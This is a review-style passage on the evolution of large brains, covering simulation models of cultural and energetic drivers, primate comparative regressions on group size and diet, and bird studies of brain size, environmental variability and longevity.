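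The model offers an explanation for why brain size goes with group size in only some kinds of animals. Muthukrishna and colleagues treated the end state of each run as a species and found a correlation of 0.72 between brain size and group size among social learners, but only 0.42 among asocial learners. In real primates, the correlation between relative neocortex size and group size is between 0.48 and 0.61. The team assumed that better-informed groups can support more members, and brain size limits how much each member can know, so some correlation was likely even though the program doesn't link brain size directly to group size. The new result is that the correlation is stronger among social learners, because they can use what a larger group knows.

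This reverses the usual reading of the social brain hypothesis, in which large groups come first and make large brains necessary. In the cultural model, knowledge supports both large brains and large groups, so a correlation between brain size and group size in living animals fits either account.

The model matches primates less well on the length of the juvenile period. Primates with larger brains have longer juvenile periods, with a correlation of about 0.61. Among simulated social learners, the correlation is only 0.17, and it depends on the species that rely most on copying. Those that rely on it moderately, which the team compares to capuchins and chimpanzees, show no clear relationship. Muthukrishna and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, since the model's second round of learning is closer to adolescence than to the whole juvenile period. All the simulated correlations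 also depend on which parameter values the team chose to run, so only their broad pattern is informative.

The model assumes that a larger brain always improves asocial learning, whatever caused it to grow. Its results therefore can't support the cultural intelligence hypothesis's claim that better social learners also become better at learning alone. Experiments are needed to test whether real brains work this way. Researchers have since compared other predictions of the model with data on whales, dolphins and cephalopods.

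### Neural networks in cooperation games

Muthukrishna and colleagues object that the label "social brain" covers several mechanisms that modellers have studied separately. In a simulation by Tamás Dávid-Barrett and Robin Dunbar, larger groups need more complex coordination. In one by Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose, males with larger brains learn better strategies for winning mates. Luke McNally, Sam Brown and Andrew Jackson modelled the mechanism closest to Humphrey's chess match, an arms race between cooperators and cheats, in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012).

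The simulated animals were small artificial neural networks that played two standard games against each other over repeated rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the snowdrift game, a player whose partner refuses to help is still better off doing the work alone than leaving it undone. A network that could take account of earlier rounds could reward cooperation and punish cheating. The networks changed through random mutation rather than gradient descent, and mutations could alter their number of neurons. Networks with higher scores, after a deduction for each neuron, left more copies.

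Selection favoured larger networks, most strongly while cooperation was becoming established. At that stage, networks gained by telling reliable partners from exploitative ones, and the more complex strategies this produced created pressure for further complexity. McNally and colleagues assumed the payoffs, the repeated meetings and a fitness penalty for each neuron, and derived from these that the networks would grow and when. The result shows that Humphrey's ratchet can work without any difficulty in finding food, but the networks had no bodies to feed, and with a high enough penalty no network would grow.

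### An energy budget for the human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, replaced such arbitrary values with measured energy requirements. Their model follows females from birth and divides the body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Each female must use energy to maintain all three before she can use any to grow. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, gives the energy needed to maintain brain tissue in the same model as 313 megajoules per kilogram a year, compared with 30 for ordinary body tissue. The benefit is that the brain learns and remembers skills for obtaining energy.

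Genes determine how a female divides her growth energy among the three tissues at each age. González-Forero and Gardner looked for a division with which no rare mutant would have more offspring over her lifetime. That division determines brain and body size in kilograms, so they could compare the results directly with real people.

Females obtain energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. An ecological challenge is one female against nature, and a cooperative challenge is two females against nature. The other two kinds are competitive, one female against another or one pair against another pair. Leaving aside help from the mother, the share of the time that a female succeeds is:

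c / (c + d)

Here c is her competence, which grows with her skill, and d is the difficulty of the challenge. In ecological and cooperative challenges, the environment sets d. If d is 1, a female who raises her competence from 1 to 3 increases her success from 50 to 75 per cent. In a competitive challenge, d is the competence of the other side. Two equally skilled rivals therefore each succeed half the time, however large their brains are.

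Competition therefore produced arms races that the animals lacked the energy to sustain. Brain size rose and fell in cycles in some runs and collapsed in others, because a female surrounded by large-brained rivals did better by breeding early than by growing. Moderate competition between individuals did enlarge brains under some conditions, but the bodies were then smaller than those of humans. Cooperation reduced brain size, since a female could rely on her partner's skill instead of spending energy on her own. González-Forero and Gardner note that naked mole-rats, the most specialised cooperative breeders among mole-rats, have the smallest brains for their body size in that group.

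McNally and colleagues reached the opposite result about cooperation because they modelled a different problem. Their networks had to choose whether to cooperate and could lose by cooperating with the wrong partner. In González-Forero and Gardner's energy model, partners automatically pool their skills, so a female gains nothing from being able to judge a partner or detect a cheat. Their result therefore applies to working together on a task and does not settle whether managing unreliable relationships favours larger brains.

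The model best matched modern humans when about 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent between groups, with almost none between individuals. It predicted an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the average for women. The percentages are shares of the challenges a female faces, not of each type's contribution to brain size. In the model, ecological challenges enlarged the brain, and social ones made it smaller than it would otherwise have been.

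Human-sized brains also required a learning curve in which young females kept gaining a good deal from each new skill instead of soon reaching strongly diminishing returns. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have kept the curve from flattening, because a learner with skilled elders always has more to learn. They did not model culture, so this is an interpretation rather than a result, but it brings their work closer to the cultural brain model. Muthukrishna and colleagues regard the two as potentially complementary, with both placing human evolution where knowledge brings large benefits and competition between individuals is weak.

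The 60 per cent figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the model's parameters. They had measurements for 13 of them, such as the upkeep of tissues, but had to choose reasonable values for nine others, including the energy memory requires. They chose values that made the model match human growth well when every challenge was ecological. An earlier study had already shown that, with these values, ecological challenges alone could produce Neanderthal-sized brains. Social challenges were therefore hardly necessary for the model to produce a brain that large, and they could have accounted for a larger share under other reasonable values.

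The fit to adult size is also less impressive than it looks, because González-Forero and Gardner could freely vary three of the four shares, the shape of the learning curve and the way partners' skills combine to match two numbers for each species, brain mass and body mass. They found near-perfect matches for six species of *Homo*. The model also gave roughly correct ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood in modern humans, but they had already taken human growth into account when choosing the nine parameters. They call the analysis an illustrative starting point.

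### Brain growth through fertility

The 2018 model gives only the end point of evolution. González-Forero's 2024 paper models the whole course, starting from brains and bodies like those of australopithecines, the small-brained relatives and probable ancestors of *Homo*. When he introduced the human mix of challenges and the more favourable learning curve, adult brain mass in the model rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg. He then examined what selection was acting on during this increase.

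His answer was the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. The model makes fertility proportional to this number and assumes that the chance of survival is the same for everyone. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. Brain size changes only because some of the same mutations affect both. In simplified notation, with m for the supply of mutations, the change in brain size at age i is:

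m × Σ L(i, j) × S(j)

The sum runs over all ages j. S(j) is the strength of selection for more follicles at age j, and it is always positive. L(i, j) measures how much mutations that enlarge the brain at age i also raise the follicle count at age j. If every L were zero, the brain would not evolve. In the simulation, L was negative for follicles early in life and positive for follicles later in life. A female who puts energy into her brain has less for reproduction at first, but her skills bring in more energy when she is older. This link to later fertility caused larger brains to evolve, and it arose only where energy was fairly difficult to obtain and learning kept bringing benefits.

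González-Forero concludes that human brain expansion can be explained without direct selection for brain size or intelligence, where "direct" means an effect on offspring that does not pass through any other trait. He also calculated total selection, which includes the effect through energy and fertility, and found that it favoured larger brains at every age at the start of the simulation. Large-brained females left more offspring, so a difficult food supply still counts as a selection pressure in the ordinary sense.

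The assumption of constant survival is more restrictive. In this model, cleverness does not help a female escape a predator or survive a drought. The model therefore excludes the benefit proposed by the cognitive buffer hypothesis, so its success is not evidence against that hypothesis. González-Forero says that other versions could include direct selection on cognitive ability. He also says that he has shown why human brains could have grown, but not why they did.

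In his model, under the human mix of challenges, lineages with large-bodied ancestors evolved human-sized brains, while some others lost their brains almost entirely. Two lineages might therefore evolve in opposite directions under the same pressure, so a small-brained lineage is weaker evidence against a proposed cause than it first appears. When all the challenges were ecological, brains grew even without a large-bodied ancestor.

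Females in the simulation also grow more slowly than real children and, unlike real girls, reach sexual maturity before their last growth spurt. The simulation uses human metabolic requirements throughout, so applying it to crows or dolphins would need new measurements.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, propose developing this approach into a general method. Researchers would express each hypothesis as a model that predicts brain and body sizes, compare the predictions with fossils and living people, and keep the models that fit best. A single run took about three days with the older method of calculation, which made such comparisons impractical, but it takes about four minutes with González-Forero's version. Leadbeater and Thornton report that the two researchers prefer simulation partly because a correlation across species doesn't show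 which trait caused the other, or whether a third factor caused both. They add that the two cannot yet explain why fertility becomes so tightly linked to brain size. The method will test the social hypotheses fairly only if someone builds equally detailed models of them, in which partners can cheat and larger brains can improve survival.

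## Group size, diet and brain size across primates

Biologists looking for the selection pressures that enlarged brains have most often compared primates, whose brains range from less than 2 g in a mouse lemur to about 1,350 g in a human. They check whether species with larger brains also live in larger groups, eat more fruit or range over more land. Different comparisons have supported the social brain hypothesis, the ecological intelligence hypothesis or a mixture of the two, partly because researchers have used different species, brain measures and statistical methods.

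### How a phylogenetic regression works

A regression estimates how much brain size changes with one feature of a species' life while the other features stay the same. A typical equation for primates is:

log(brain) = a + b₁ log(body) + b₂ log(group) + b₃ leaf + e

Here brain, body and group are a species' average brain size, body mass and group size, and leaf is 1 for leaf-eaters and 0 for other species. The residual, e, is the part of brain size that the other terms don't explain. Because the sizes are entered as logarithms, their coefficients describe proportional changes. If b₂ is 0.1, doubling group size multiplies the expected brain size by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7 per cent.

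An ordinary regression minimizes the sum of squared residuals and treats every species as independent evidence. To correct for shared descent, researchers use a dated family tree and assume that brain size drifted at random along each branch. Two species share drift until their lineages split, so the expected correlation between their residuals equals the fraction of the tree's depth that they share. On a tree 73 million years deep, species that split 7.3 million years ago have an expected correlation of 0.9, and species that split at the root have an expected correlation of zero.

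The researcher then enters the correlation for every pair of species in a table, V, and calculates the coefficients, β:

β = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

The list y holds the species' log brain sizes, and the table X holds the predictors. Using the inverse of V gives less weight to information that related species share. Two species with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.05 independent species in an estimate of the average. But a difference between them counts for more than usual, because shared descent cannot explain why one has a larger brain than the other.

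Many researchers also estimate Pagel's λ, a number that multiplies all the correlations between species. At λ = 0 the calculation becomes an ordinary regression, and at λ = 1 relatives resemble each other as much as they would under random drift.

### From group size to diet

Dunbar published his main evidence for the social brain hypothesis in 1992, using averages for 38 primate genera. He compared mean group size with the neocortex ratio, and the best-known version of his equation is:

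log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

Dunbar's equation predicts groups of 13 for a neocortex ratio of 2 and groups of 51 for a ratio of 3. For the human ratio, about 4.1, it predicts 148, which is the source of the claim that people can maintain about 150 relationships. The neocortex ratio accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in log group size. The equation does not correct for shared descent. Group size is the outcome in the equation because Dunbar thought that the neocortex limits how many companions an animal can keep track of. Many later researchers made brain size the outcome and group size a possible cause, but the correlation alone is no reason to prefer either arrangement.

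Dunbar also plotted the neocortex ratio against the percentage of fruit in the diet and found no relationship. The anthropologist Alex DeCasien describes both plots in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* and says they convinced her as a student. She later noticed that one study found the largest brains in monogamous primates, while another found them in species where both sexes have several mates. The researchers in both studies claimed their results supported the social brain hypothesis, and they had used different species.

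DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) assembled data on 144 primate species, whereas earlier studies had used at most 43. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, they controlled for body size and shared ancestry and found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters. Group size, mating system and social system did not predict brain size. The researchers suggested that spatial memory, extractive foraging and a richer energy supply might explain the link with fruit.

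Dunbar replied in Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big* that diet limits brain size while social life causes it to grow, so the two are not rival explanations. He also objected that DeCasien's team had measured whole brains instead of the neocortex. DeCasien told the magazine that diet, social demands and brains had probably evolved together.

### Results that change with the data

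Later that year, *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton, 2017) ran the same regression on two collections of field data, each covering about a hundred species. Karin Isler had compiled one, and Charles Nunn and Carel van Schaik the other. Both analyses used the same brain volumes. The predictors were group size, diet, home range (the area a group uses), whether the animals are active by day or night, and whether they live on the ground or in trees. The table shows which predictors had a statistically significant link with brain size after allowing for body mass.

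| Species compared | Isler's data | Nunn and van Schaik's data |
|---|---|---|
| All available species | Home range, activity period | Home range |
| The same species in both | Diet | Home range |
| No species in common | Diet | None |

Group size was not significant in any of these regressions. Powell and colleagues also compared models with different combinations of predictors. For the full collections, all seven of the best-supported models included home range, and two included group size.

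Even the home range effect is small. In estimates that allow for uncertainty in the family tree, a species with twice the home range has a brain 1.7 per cent larger in Isler's data and 3 per cent larger in the other collection. Body mass alone explained 77 per cent of the variation in brain size in Isler's data and 73 per cent in the other. Adding all five predictors raised these figures to only 80 and 75 per cent.

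Some of the disagreement between the two collections probably comes from reducing a flexible animal's behaviour to one number. Powell and colleagues mention a single population of yellow baboons whose groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Across all baboons, estimates of group size vary about 20-fold and estimates of home range about 100-fold. Brain measurements can also vary between sources. In *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses of cognitive evolution*, Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022) found substantial differences between datasets covering more than 1,000 bird species.

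Powell's team also tested whether the choice of species could explain Dunbar's result. Most of the evidence for the social brain hypothesis comes from brains that the anatomist Heinz Stephan and his colleagues measured. When Powell's team restricted both collections to Stephan's species, the best model in each included group size and leaf-eating. The link with group size returned even though the team still used whole-brain volume. This weakens Dunbar's objection that DeCasien's team missed the link because they did not measure the neocortex.

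Dunbar prefers Stephan's data because most larger datasets estimate brain size from the volume of the skull cavity, which is typically 5 to 10 per cent greater than that of the brain. They may also combine brain and body measurements from different populations, even though body size can vary by up to 50 per cent between populations of a species. Stephan's measurements come from the same individual animals. But his sample is small and may not be representative, and if the group-size effect holds for primates in general, it should also appear in larger samples. *Why big brains?* (2021) gives the social hypothesis some support, reporting a link between whole-brain volume and two measures of social life, but diet was the more consistent predictor and appeared in every best-fitting primate model.

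### Allowing for slow adaptation

A standard phylogenetic regression relates each species' brain to its present way of life, as if brain size had adjusted immediately. A monkey whose ancestors recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a brain that evolved under the old diet. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, therefore used a model in which brain size moves gradually towards an optimum. Without the adjustment for body mass, its main equation is:

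dy = −α(y − θ)dt + σdB

The change in log brain size, dy, has two parts. One moves y towards θ, the best size for the species' diet and social life, at a speed set by α. The other is random change of strength σ. A lineage takes ln(2)/α years, on average, to cover half the distance to a new optimum. The estimate of this half-life for New World monkeys was 1.3 million years, so their lineages would cover three quarters of the distance in about 2.6 million years.

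Across all 128 species in the main analysis, adaptation appeared so slow that the team could not reliably estimate the optima. They instead estimated trends, meaning how much brain size would differ between two lineages that had each spent the whole 73 million years of the family tree in a different way of life. Body mass explained about 80 per cent of the variation in brain size. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the rest.

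Mating system had a large effect. In some primates, each male's range covers the ranges of several females that live alone. In others, several males and females live together and both sexes have more than one mate. Among species that do not depend on leaves, the model predicts that living in such groups would make brains about three times as large after 73 million years. However, a major shift to group living happened near the origin of monkeys and apes, around the time their ancestors became active by day. Because the result depends heavily on this one event, it is weak evidence about whether group living or daytime activity affected brain size.

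Leaf-eating had the opposite effect. In species with several males and females per group, it would make brains almost 50 per cent smaller over the same period, and in species with solitary females, 36 per cent smaller. Both estimates are very uncertain, with a standard error nearly as large as the effect in one case and larger in the other. The overall model still fitted the data much better than one with body mass alone.

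Grabowski and colleagues interpret the diet effect differently from DeCasien's team. The ancestors of monkeys and apes probably ate fruit, so fruit-eaters may have larger brains than leaf-eaters because brains shrank in lineages that switched to leaves. Leaf-eaters need large digestive systems, which may leave less energy for the brain. Howler monkeys appear to have lost brain size after such a switch. If so, the difference between howlers and spider monkeys in Milton's comparison is at least partly due to a loss in howlers. But Grabowski and colleagues also allow that finding fruit may have favored keeping large brains in the lineages that continued to eat it.

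These findings support a role for social life, but not Dunbar's prediction about group size. Once the model included mating system, brains were 2.7 per cent smaller for each doubling of group size, a pattern that came entirely from lemurs and their relatives. The results for mating system also depend on the other predictors. Among monkeys and apes that do not eat mainly leaves, relative brain size grew fastest in species that live in groups with one male and several females. When Grabowski and colleagues left diet out, that mating system predicted slower brain growth than one with several males. They conclude that no single rule explains brain size in all primates.

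### Neocortex, whole brain and body size

Social brain researchers have an explanation for these conflicting results. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) collected 44 published analyses and sorted them by brain measure. Each entry in the table below gives the number of analyses that found a significant link, out of the number that tested for one.

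| Feature tested | Absolute brain size | Neocortex ratio | Relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social life | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 15 |
| Cognition, innovation and culture | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
| Ecology | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 | Leaf-eating 6 of 7; home range 1 of 5 |

Shultz and Dunbar conclude that absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio reflect what an animal can do, while relative brain size reflects whether it can sustain a large brain. If so, studies that control for body mass would tend to find that diet predicts brain size, even if large brains evolved because of social life.

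The pattern is striking, but there is less independent evidence for it than the counts suggest. Several of the analyses share brain data, as Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge, and researchers may have left some negative results unreported. Studies that reuse Stephan's species could keep finding the same link between group size and the neocortex ratio. Many papers did not report enough information to calculate effect sizes, so Shultz and Dunbar combined the studies' p-values instead. A combined p-value can show that a link probably exists, but not how large it is. Only two analyses tested ecology against absolute brain size, too few to show that the two are unrelated.

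The two researchers also object to routinely controlling for body mass. Doing so changes the question from which species have more processing capacity to which have larger brains than expected for their bodies. The objection is reasonable, since a large animal may benefit from every extra neuron regardless of its weight. But without the control, anything that correlates with body size will also appear to correlate with brain size.

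To see which behaviours occur together, Shultz and Dunbar recorded whether each of 129 species showed 11 behaviours, then averaged the results into 68 genera. They used principal component analysis, which finds groups of traits that vary together. One component, which accounted for 52 per cent of the variation, combined innovation, social learning, extractive foraging, tool use, deception, coalitions and policing (stepping in to stop fights). Another component, which accounted for 24 per cent, combined cooperative breeding, care by fathers and other helpers, and joint defence of a range.

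Scores on the 52 per cent component rose with group size, which explained only about 15 per cent of their variation. They also rose with absolute brain size, neocortex volume and the neocortex ratio, but not significantly with the breadth of the diet. Shultz and Dunbar take this as a sign of a general ability that primates use for both social and practical problems. If that is right, we cannot tell from these data which kind of problem selected for it, because tool use and hidden food belong to the same component as deception and alliances.

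One of their regressions also casts doubt on the sharp contrast between absolute and relative brain size. With absolute brain size as the only predictor of the complexity score, its coefficient was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.11. Adding body mass left the coefficient almost unchanged, at 0.45, but raised the standard error to 0.56, because brain and body size are too closely correlated to separate their effects in these data. Relative brain size may therefore be linked to the complexity score, even though the estimate was too imprecise to detect it.

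Shultz and Dunbar used path analysis, which combines several regressions into a diagram of possible causes. Whole-brain size was associated with body size, group size and fruit-eating. When they separated the neocortex from the rest of the brain, larger groups were associated with a larger neocortex, while eating more fruit was associated with a smaller neocortex and a larger volume for the rest of the brain. They interpreted this as evidence that social life acted on the neocortex and diet supplied the energy. Powell and colleagues had already objected to the method. Path analysis can show whether a proposed set of causes fits the correlations, but other sets may fit equally well, and errors in the field data affect it as much as they affect any regression.

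### Evidence from single brain regions

If foraging and social life require different abilities, their effects may be clearer in particular parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, 2024) measured two areas at the front of the brain, the frontal pole and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in 16 species. Laboratory studies connect the first with metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and the second with working memory.

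For the frontal pole, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the whole brain, the best model contained body mass, daily travel distance and population density. Bouret and colleagues treated distance as a measure of foraging and density as a measure of social life. On a standardised scale, the effects on the whole brain were 0.42 for distance and 0.35 for density, and the effects on the frontal pole were 0.36 and 0.38. Density had less influence on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which fits the view that the frontal pole has a larger social role.

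The differences are too small to be strong evidence. The volumes of the two areas and the whole brain were correlated with one another at 0.99. When the team added whole-brain volume to the model for the frontal pole, neither distance nor density had a significant effect. Removing any one of four species also made the effect of density on the whole brain non-significant. The labels are also disputable, because Dunbar and Shultz treated daily travel as a social demand in their work on self-control.

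Grabowski and colleagues cite a broader analysis of 33 brain regions, with between 17 and 58 species for each. Both diet and social life affected the sizes of individual regions. Areas for spatial memory, including the hippocampus, were relatively larger in species with poorer diets and smaller groups, which fits poorly with the idea that remembering fruit trees enlarged fruit-eaters' brains. Visual areas were larger in day-active species with better diets and larger groups, so better vision may account for some of the growth that researchers have attributed to memory or social reasoning. Grabowski and colleagues also list a study that linked the hippocampus to group size and home range but not to diet, which suggests that measuring single regions has not resolved the disagreement.

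### Direction of cause and the energy supply

The correlation between group size and brain size does not show which caused the other, but Shultz and Dunbar support the social explanation by pointing to the order of events. Stable groups appeared when primates became active by day, whereas tool use and extractive foraging occur in only a few lineages and mostly began later. Social life could therefore have enlarged the brain before animals used it for clever foraging. But Shultz and Dunbar compare group living only with the most elaborate ways of getting food. Fruit-eating is also old, and finding scattered fruit requires no tools.

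The same overlap makes it hard to choose what to control for. Larger groups need more food and generally travel over larger areas, as Shultz and Dunbar point out. If group size causes home ranges to grow, a regression that holds home range constant removes part of the effect of group size. If scattered food forces animals to range widely and also determines how many can live together, leaving home range out makes an effect of foraging look like an effect of group size. The data fit either account, so a researcher has to choose between them before running the regression.

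Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, tried to determine the direction of causation by comparing pairs of related species. An older hypothesis held that larger bodies evolve first and brains catch up later. Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn had tested it by checking whether, in recently split pairs, the larger-bodied species had a smaller brain than expected, and they found no such lag. Dunbar reanalysed their data with newer molecular dates and did find one, although the time since the split explained only 20 per cent of the variation. Among monkeys and apes, the brains in many older pairs had grown beyond the size expected for the body.

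Dunbar also sorted the pairs into five clusters and reported much closer relationships within them, with an average correlation of 0.93. That figure is weak evidence, because he grouped the pairs by their distance from a sloping line. Pairs at a similar distance from such a line inevitably lie close to a line of their own.

In the same data, pairs that differed more in group size also differed more in relative brain size, with a correlation of 0.61. The correlation with fruit in the diet was 0.42. Dunbar then tested the six orders in which group size, brain size and body size could influence one another. Only group size to brain size to body size was significant (p = 0.028). He concludes that predation favoured larger groups, larger groups favoured larger brains, and a richer diet and larger bodies helped meet the energy demand.

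This account is coherent, but the test gives it little support, because one p-value of 0.028 among six tests could easily arise by chance. The data also cover only living species, so we cannot tell from them which trait changed first, and predation or another unmeasured factor could have affected group size and brain size separately. The pairs again come from Stephan's dataset, in which group size is already known to be a good predictor.

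DeCasien agrees with Dunbar that a better diet only makes a larger brain possible. If leaf-eaters have small brains because digestion uses so much of their energy, diet would correlate with brain size even if fruit were easy to find. Powell and colleagues reply that an energy limit should link brain size more strongly to diet than to home range, but they found that home range predicted brain size more consistently. Their reply is only moderately strong, because diet and home range are closely related and their effects are hard to separate. Even if an energy limit were confirmed, it would not show that social life made a larger brain worthwhile. Fruit provides more energy than leaves and is also harder to find, so testing the effect of energy separately from the difficulty of finding food would require foods that are high in energy but easy to find, or low in energy but hard to find.

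## Variable environments and brain size in birds

Birds are a good group for testing the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that large brains evolved as protection against changing conditions. Tests in primates have been inconclusive, perhaps because most primates live in the tropics, where conditions are fairly mild. Birds live everywhere from rainforest to tundra, and parrots have brains about as large for their bodies as primates do.

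The hypothesis requires that changing conditions create problems an animal can solve by behaving differently, and that animals with larger brains solve them better. These solutions must prevent enough deaths for larger-brained animals to live longer. The animals must also produce enough offspring in those extra years to make up for the drawbacks of a large brain, since large-brained birds generally need longer parental care and raise fewer young.

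A calculation with invented figures shows how demanding the last condition is. Suppose a bird that has reached the age of one survives each further year with probability s, and puts off breeding for d years. The number of breeding seasons it can expect is:

s^d / (1 − s)

A small-brained bird that first breeds at the age of one and has a 60 per cent chance of surviving each year can expect 2.5 breeding seasons. A larger-brained bird that starts a year later needs a yearly survival rate of about 71 per cent to match that. With 80 per cent survival it can expect four seasons, and it will raise more young over its lifetime if it raises more than five eighths as many per season as the small-brained bird.

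### Innovation and survival in new places

Ornithologists often publish short notes about birds eating something new or feeding in an unfamiliar way. Louis Lefebvre realised that these notes could be used to measure flexibility. His measure, the innovation rate, is the number of new feeding behaviours reported for a species or group. According to *Waterbird solves the string-pull test*, he and his colleagues first showed, across 17 orders of birds, that groups with relatively larger forebrains had more feeding innovations. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* describes a later database of more than 3,800 reports from 204 journals published between 1960 and 2018. Lefebvre's 2013 review of this work, *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins*, links innovation, tool use and social learning to the size of two areas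 of the bird forebrain, the mesopallium and nidopallium.

Counts of published notes depend partly on how closely people watch each species, so laboratory tests are a useful check. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild and brain size in passerines* reports tests on 203 birds from 15 species of perching birds. Species that were better at getting hidden food out of an apparatus had larger brains and had invented more feeding techniques in the wild. But brain size was unrelated to self-control or to reversal learning, in which a bird must switch to a new cue when the old one stops leading to food. This fits poorly with the buffer hypothesis, because a change in conditions seems to require giving up habits that no longer work. The technical intelligence hypothesis also predicts the link between brain size and skill at extracting food.

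The most direct evidence about survival comes from birds that people have released outside their native range. Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 such introductions in 2005 and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, as were species with higher innovation rates. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) cites similar results on brain size for introduced mammals, reptiles and amphibians. These studies avoid a common problem with comparisons across species, because the birds already had large brains when they arrived, so the new surroundings cannot have produced them.

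It is less clear that large-brained birds survive because they innovate. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found practically no correlation between brain size and innovation in 144 introduced species, with coefficients between −0.09 and zero. These simple correlations did not account for shared ancestry and covered only introduced species, so they do not overturn the wider pattern. But they suggest that brain size and innovation may help introduced birds in partly separate ways.

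If large brains protect birds from bad years, they should also do so in species that stay where they are. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017) reasoned in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* that the numbers of large-brained species should then change less from year to year. They examined 126 land bird species in the North American Breeding Bird Survey, a yearly count that began in 1966. Species with relatively larger brains had steadier populations and were less affected by environmental variation. Slow breeding could contribute to this steadiness, since a species that raises few young cannot multiply quickly after a good year.

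### Brain size and lifespan

If flexible behaviour prevents deaths, large-brained species should live longer. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found this pattern in 384 species from 23 orders after controlling for body mass, clutch size, incubation time, latitude and whether the records came from captive or wild birds. The relationship was fairly weak. They also found that most of the divergence in brain size came before the divergence in lifespan, as the buffer hypothesis requires.

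Minias and Podlaszczuk used maximum recorded lifespan, which depends on how many birds people have followed, although they roughly allowed for this by sorting species into three classes of sample size. In *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (2022), Smeele, Conde and colleagues used a better measure, life expectancy at birth, which they estimated for 217 species from zoo records of 133,818 parrots. It ranged from less than two years in one small fig parrot species to more than 35 years in the scarlet macaw.

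The parrot study also tested a rival explanation, a version of the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that the energy a brain needs limits its size. In this version, large brains go with long lives only because they take a long time to grow, which slows the whole life cycle. The link between brain size and life expectancy should then disappear when development time is held constant. For each standard deviation of extra brain size, life expectancy rose by 0.22 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Controlling for clutch size and the time from laying to leaving the nest reduced this only to 0.18, and it was 0.16 in a smaller sample that also included age at first breeding. Development time itself had no clear effect.

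Zoo parrots have regular meals and no predators, so their flexibility can do little to keep them alive there. The longer lives of large-brained parrots in zoos must therefore mostly reflect slower ageing. This still fits the buffer hypothesis if flexibility helped their wild ancestors avoid starvation and predators. More of them would then have reached old age, so natural selection would have acted more strongly against the effects of ageing. The zoo data cannot show that this happened.

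Long lives could instead have led to large brains. According to the delayed benefits hypothesis, a diet that takes skill to obtain first made adult lives longer, and large brains then evolved because there was more time to benefit from learning. If so, Smeele and colleagues would expect diet to strongly affect life expectancy, and they found no strong effect. But they classified diets by protein content, which is a poor measure of how hard the food is to get. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against slow development as the explanation than against delayed benefits.

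Silva (2020), in *A synergistic approach explains the evolutionary connection between brain size and longevity*, describes a path analysis in which Jiménez-Ortega and colleagues found a direct link between brain size and lifespan across birds, even after allowing for body size and the pace of breeding. Silva nevertheless calls direct evidence for the buffer hypothesis poor. Changing conditions are only one of the many causes of death that a long-lived species avoids.

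### Large and small brains in seasonal regions

The hypothesis also predicts larger brains where conditions vary more. To test this, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured brain volume in 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species by filling the skulls with lead shot. For each species' range, they used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much plant growth varied within and between years, and how long snow lay on the ground.

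Among species that stay in one region all year, relative brain size rose with all three measures. The team combined the measures into two scales, one mainly for seasonal, snowy, high-latitude conditions and the other for year-to-year changes at lower latitudes, such as occasional droughts. Relative brain size was greater at the more variable end of both scales. This held after the team accounted for diet, habitat, development and three measures of social life, none of which predicted brain size.

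The effect is small, however. The full model accounted for over 87 per cent of the variation in brain size, mostly through body size, and environmental variation accounted for only 4 per cent. Environmental variation's share was 44 per cent among owls and 19 per cent among woodpeckers and their relatives, but estimates for single orders are less reliable because they use fewer species.

Migratory birds avoid much of the environmental variation by leaving for the winter, and their brain size was unrelated to it. They also had smaller brains than residents, and the farther they travelled, the smaller their brains were. Migrants may need less flexibility, or long flights may leave less energy for the brain. A difference between residents and migrants can therefore arise because migrants' brains shrank, even if residents' brains did not grow.

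Hooper and colleagues examined how much such findings depend on the data. Of the 1,473 bird species in their collection, 1,057 had brain measurements in more than one dataset. The worst case was the maroon-bellied parakeet, whose range of estimates overlapped with those of 159 other species. The overlap could be even greater for body mass, where estimates for the three-banded plover overlapped with those of 759 species, about a third of the sample. One dataset listed the blue-breasted fairywren at 0.98 g instead of 9.8 g, an error that makes its brain look much larger relative to its body than it is.

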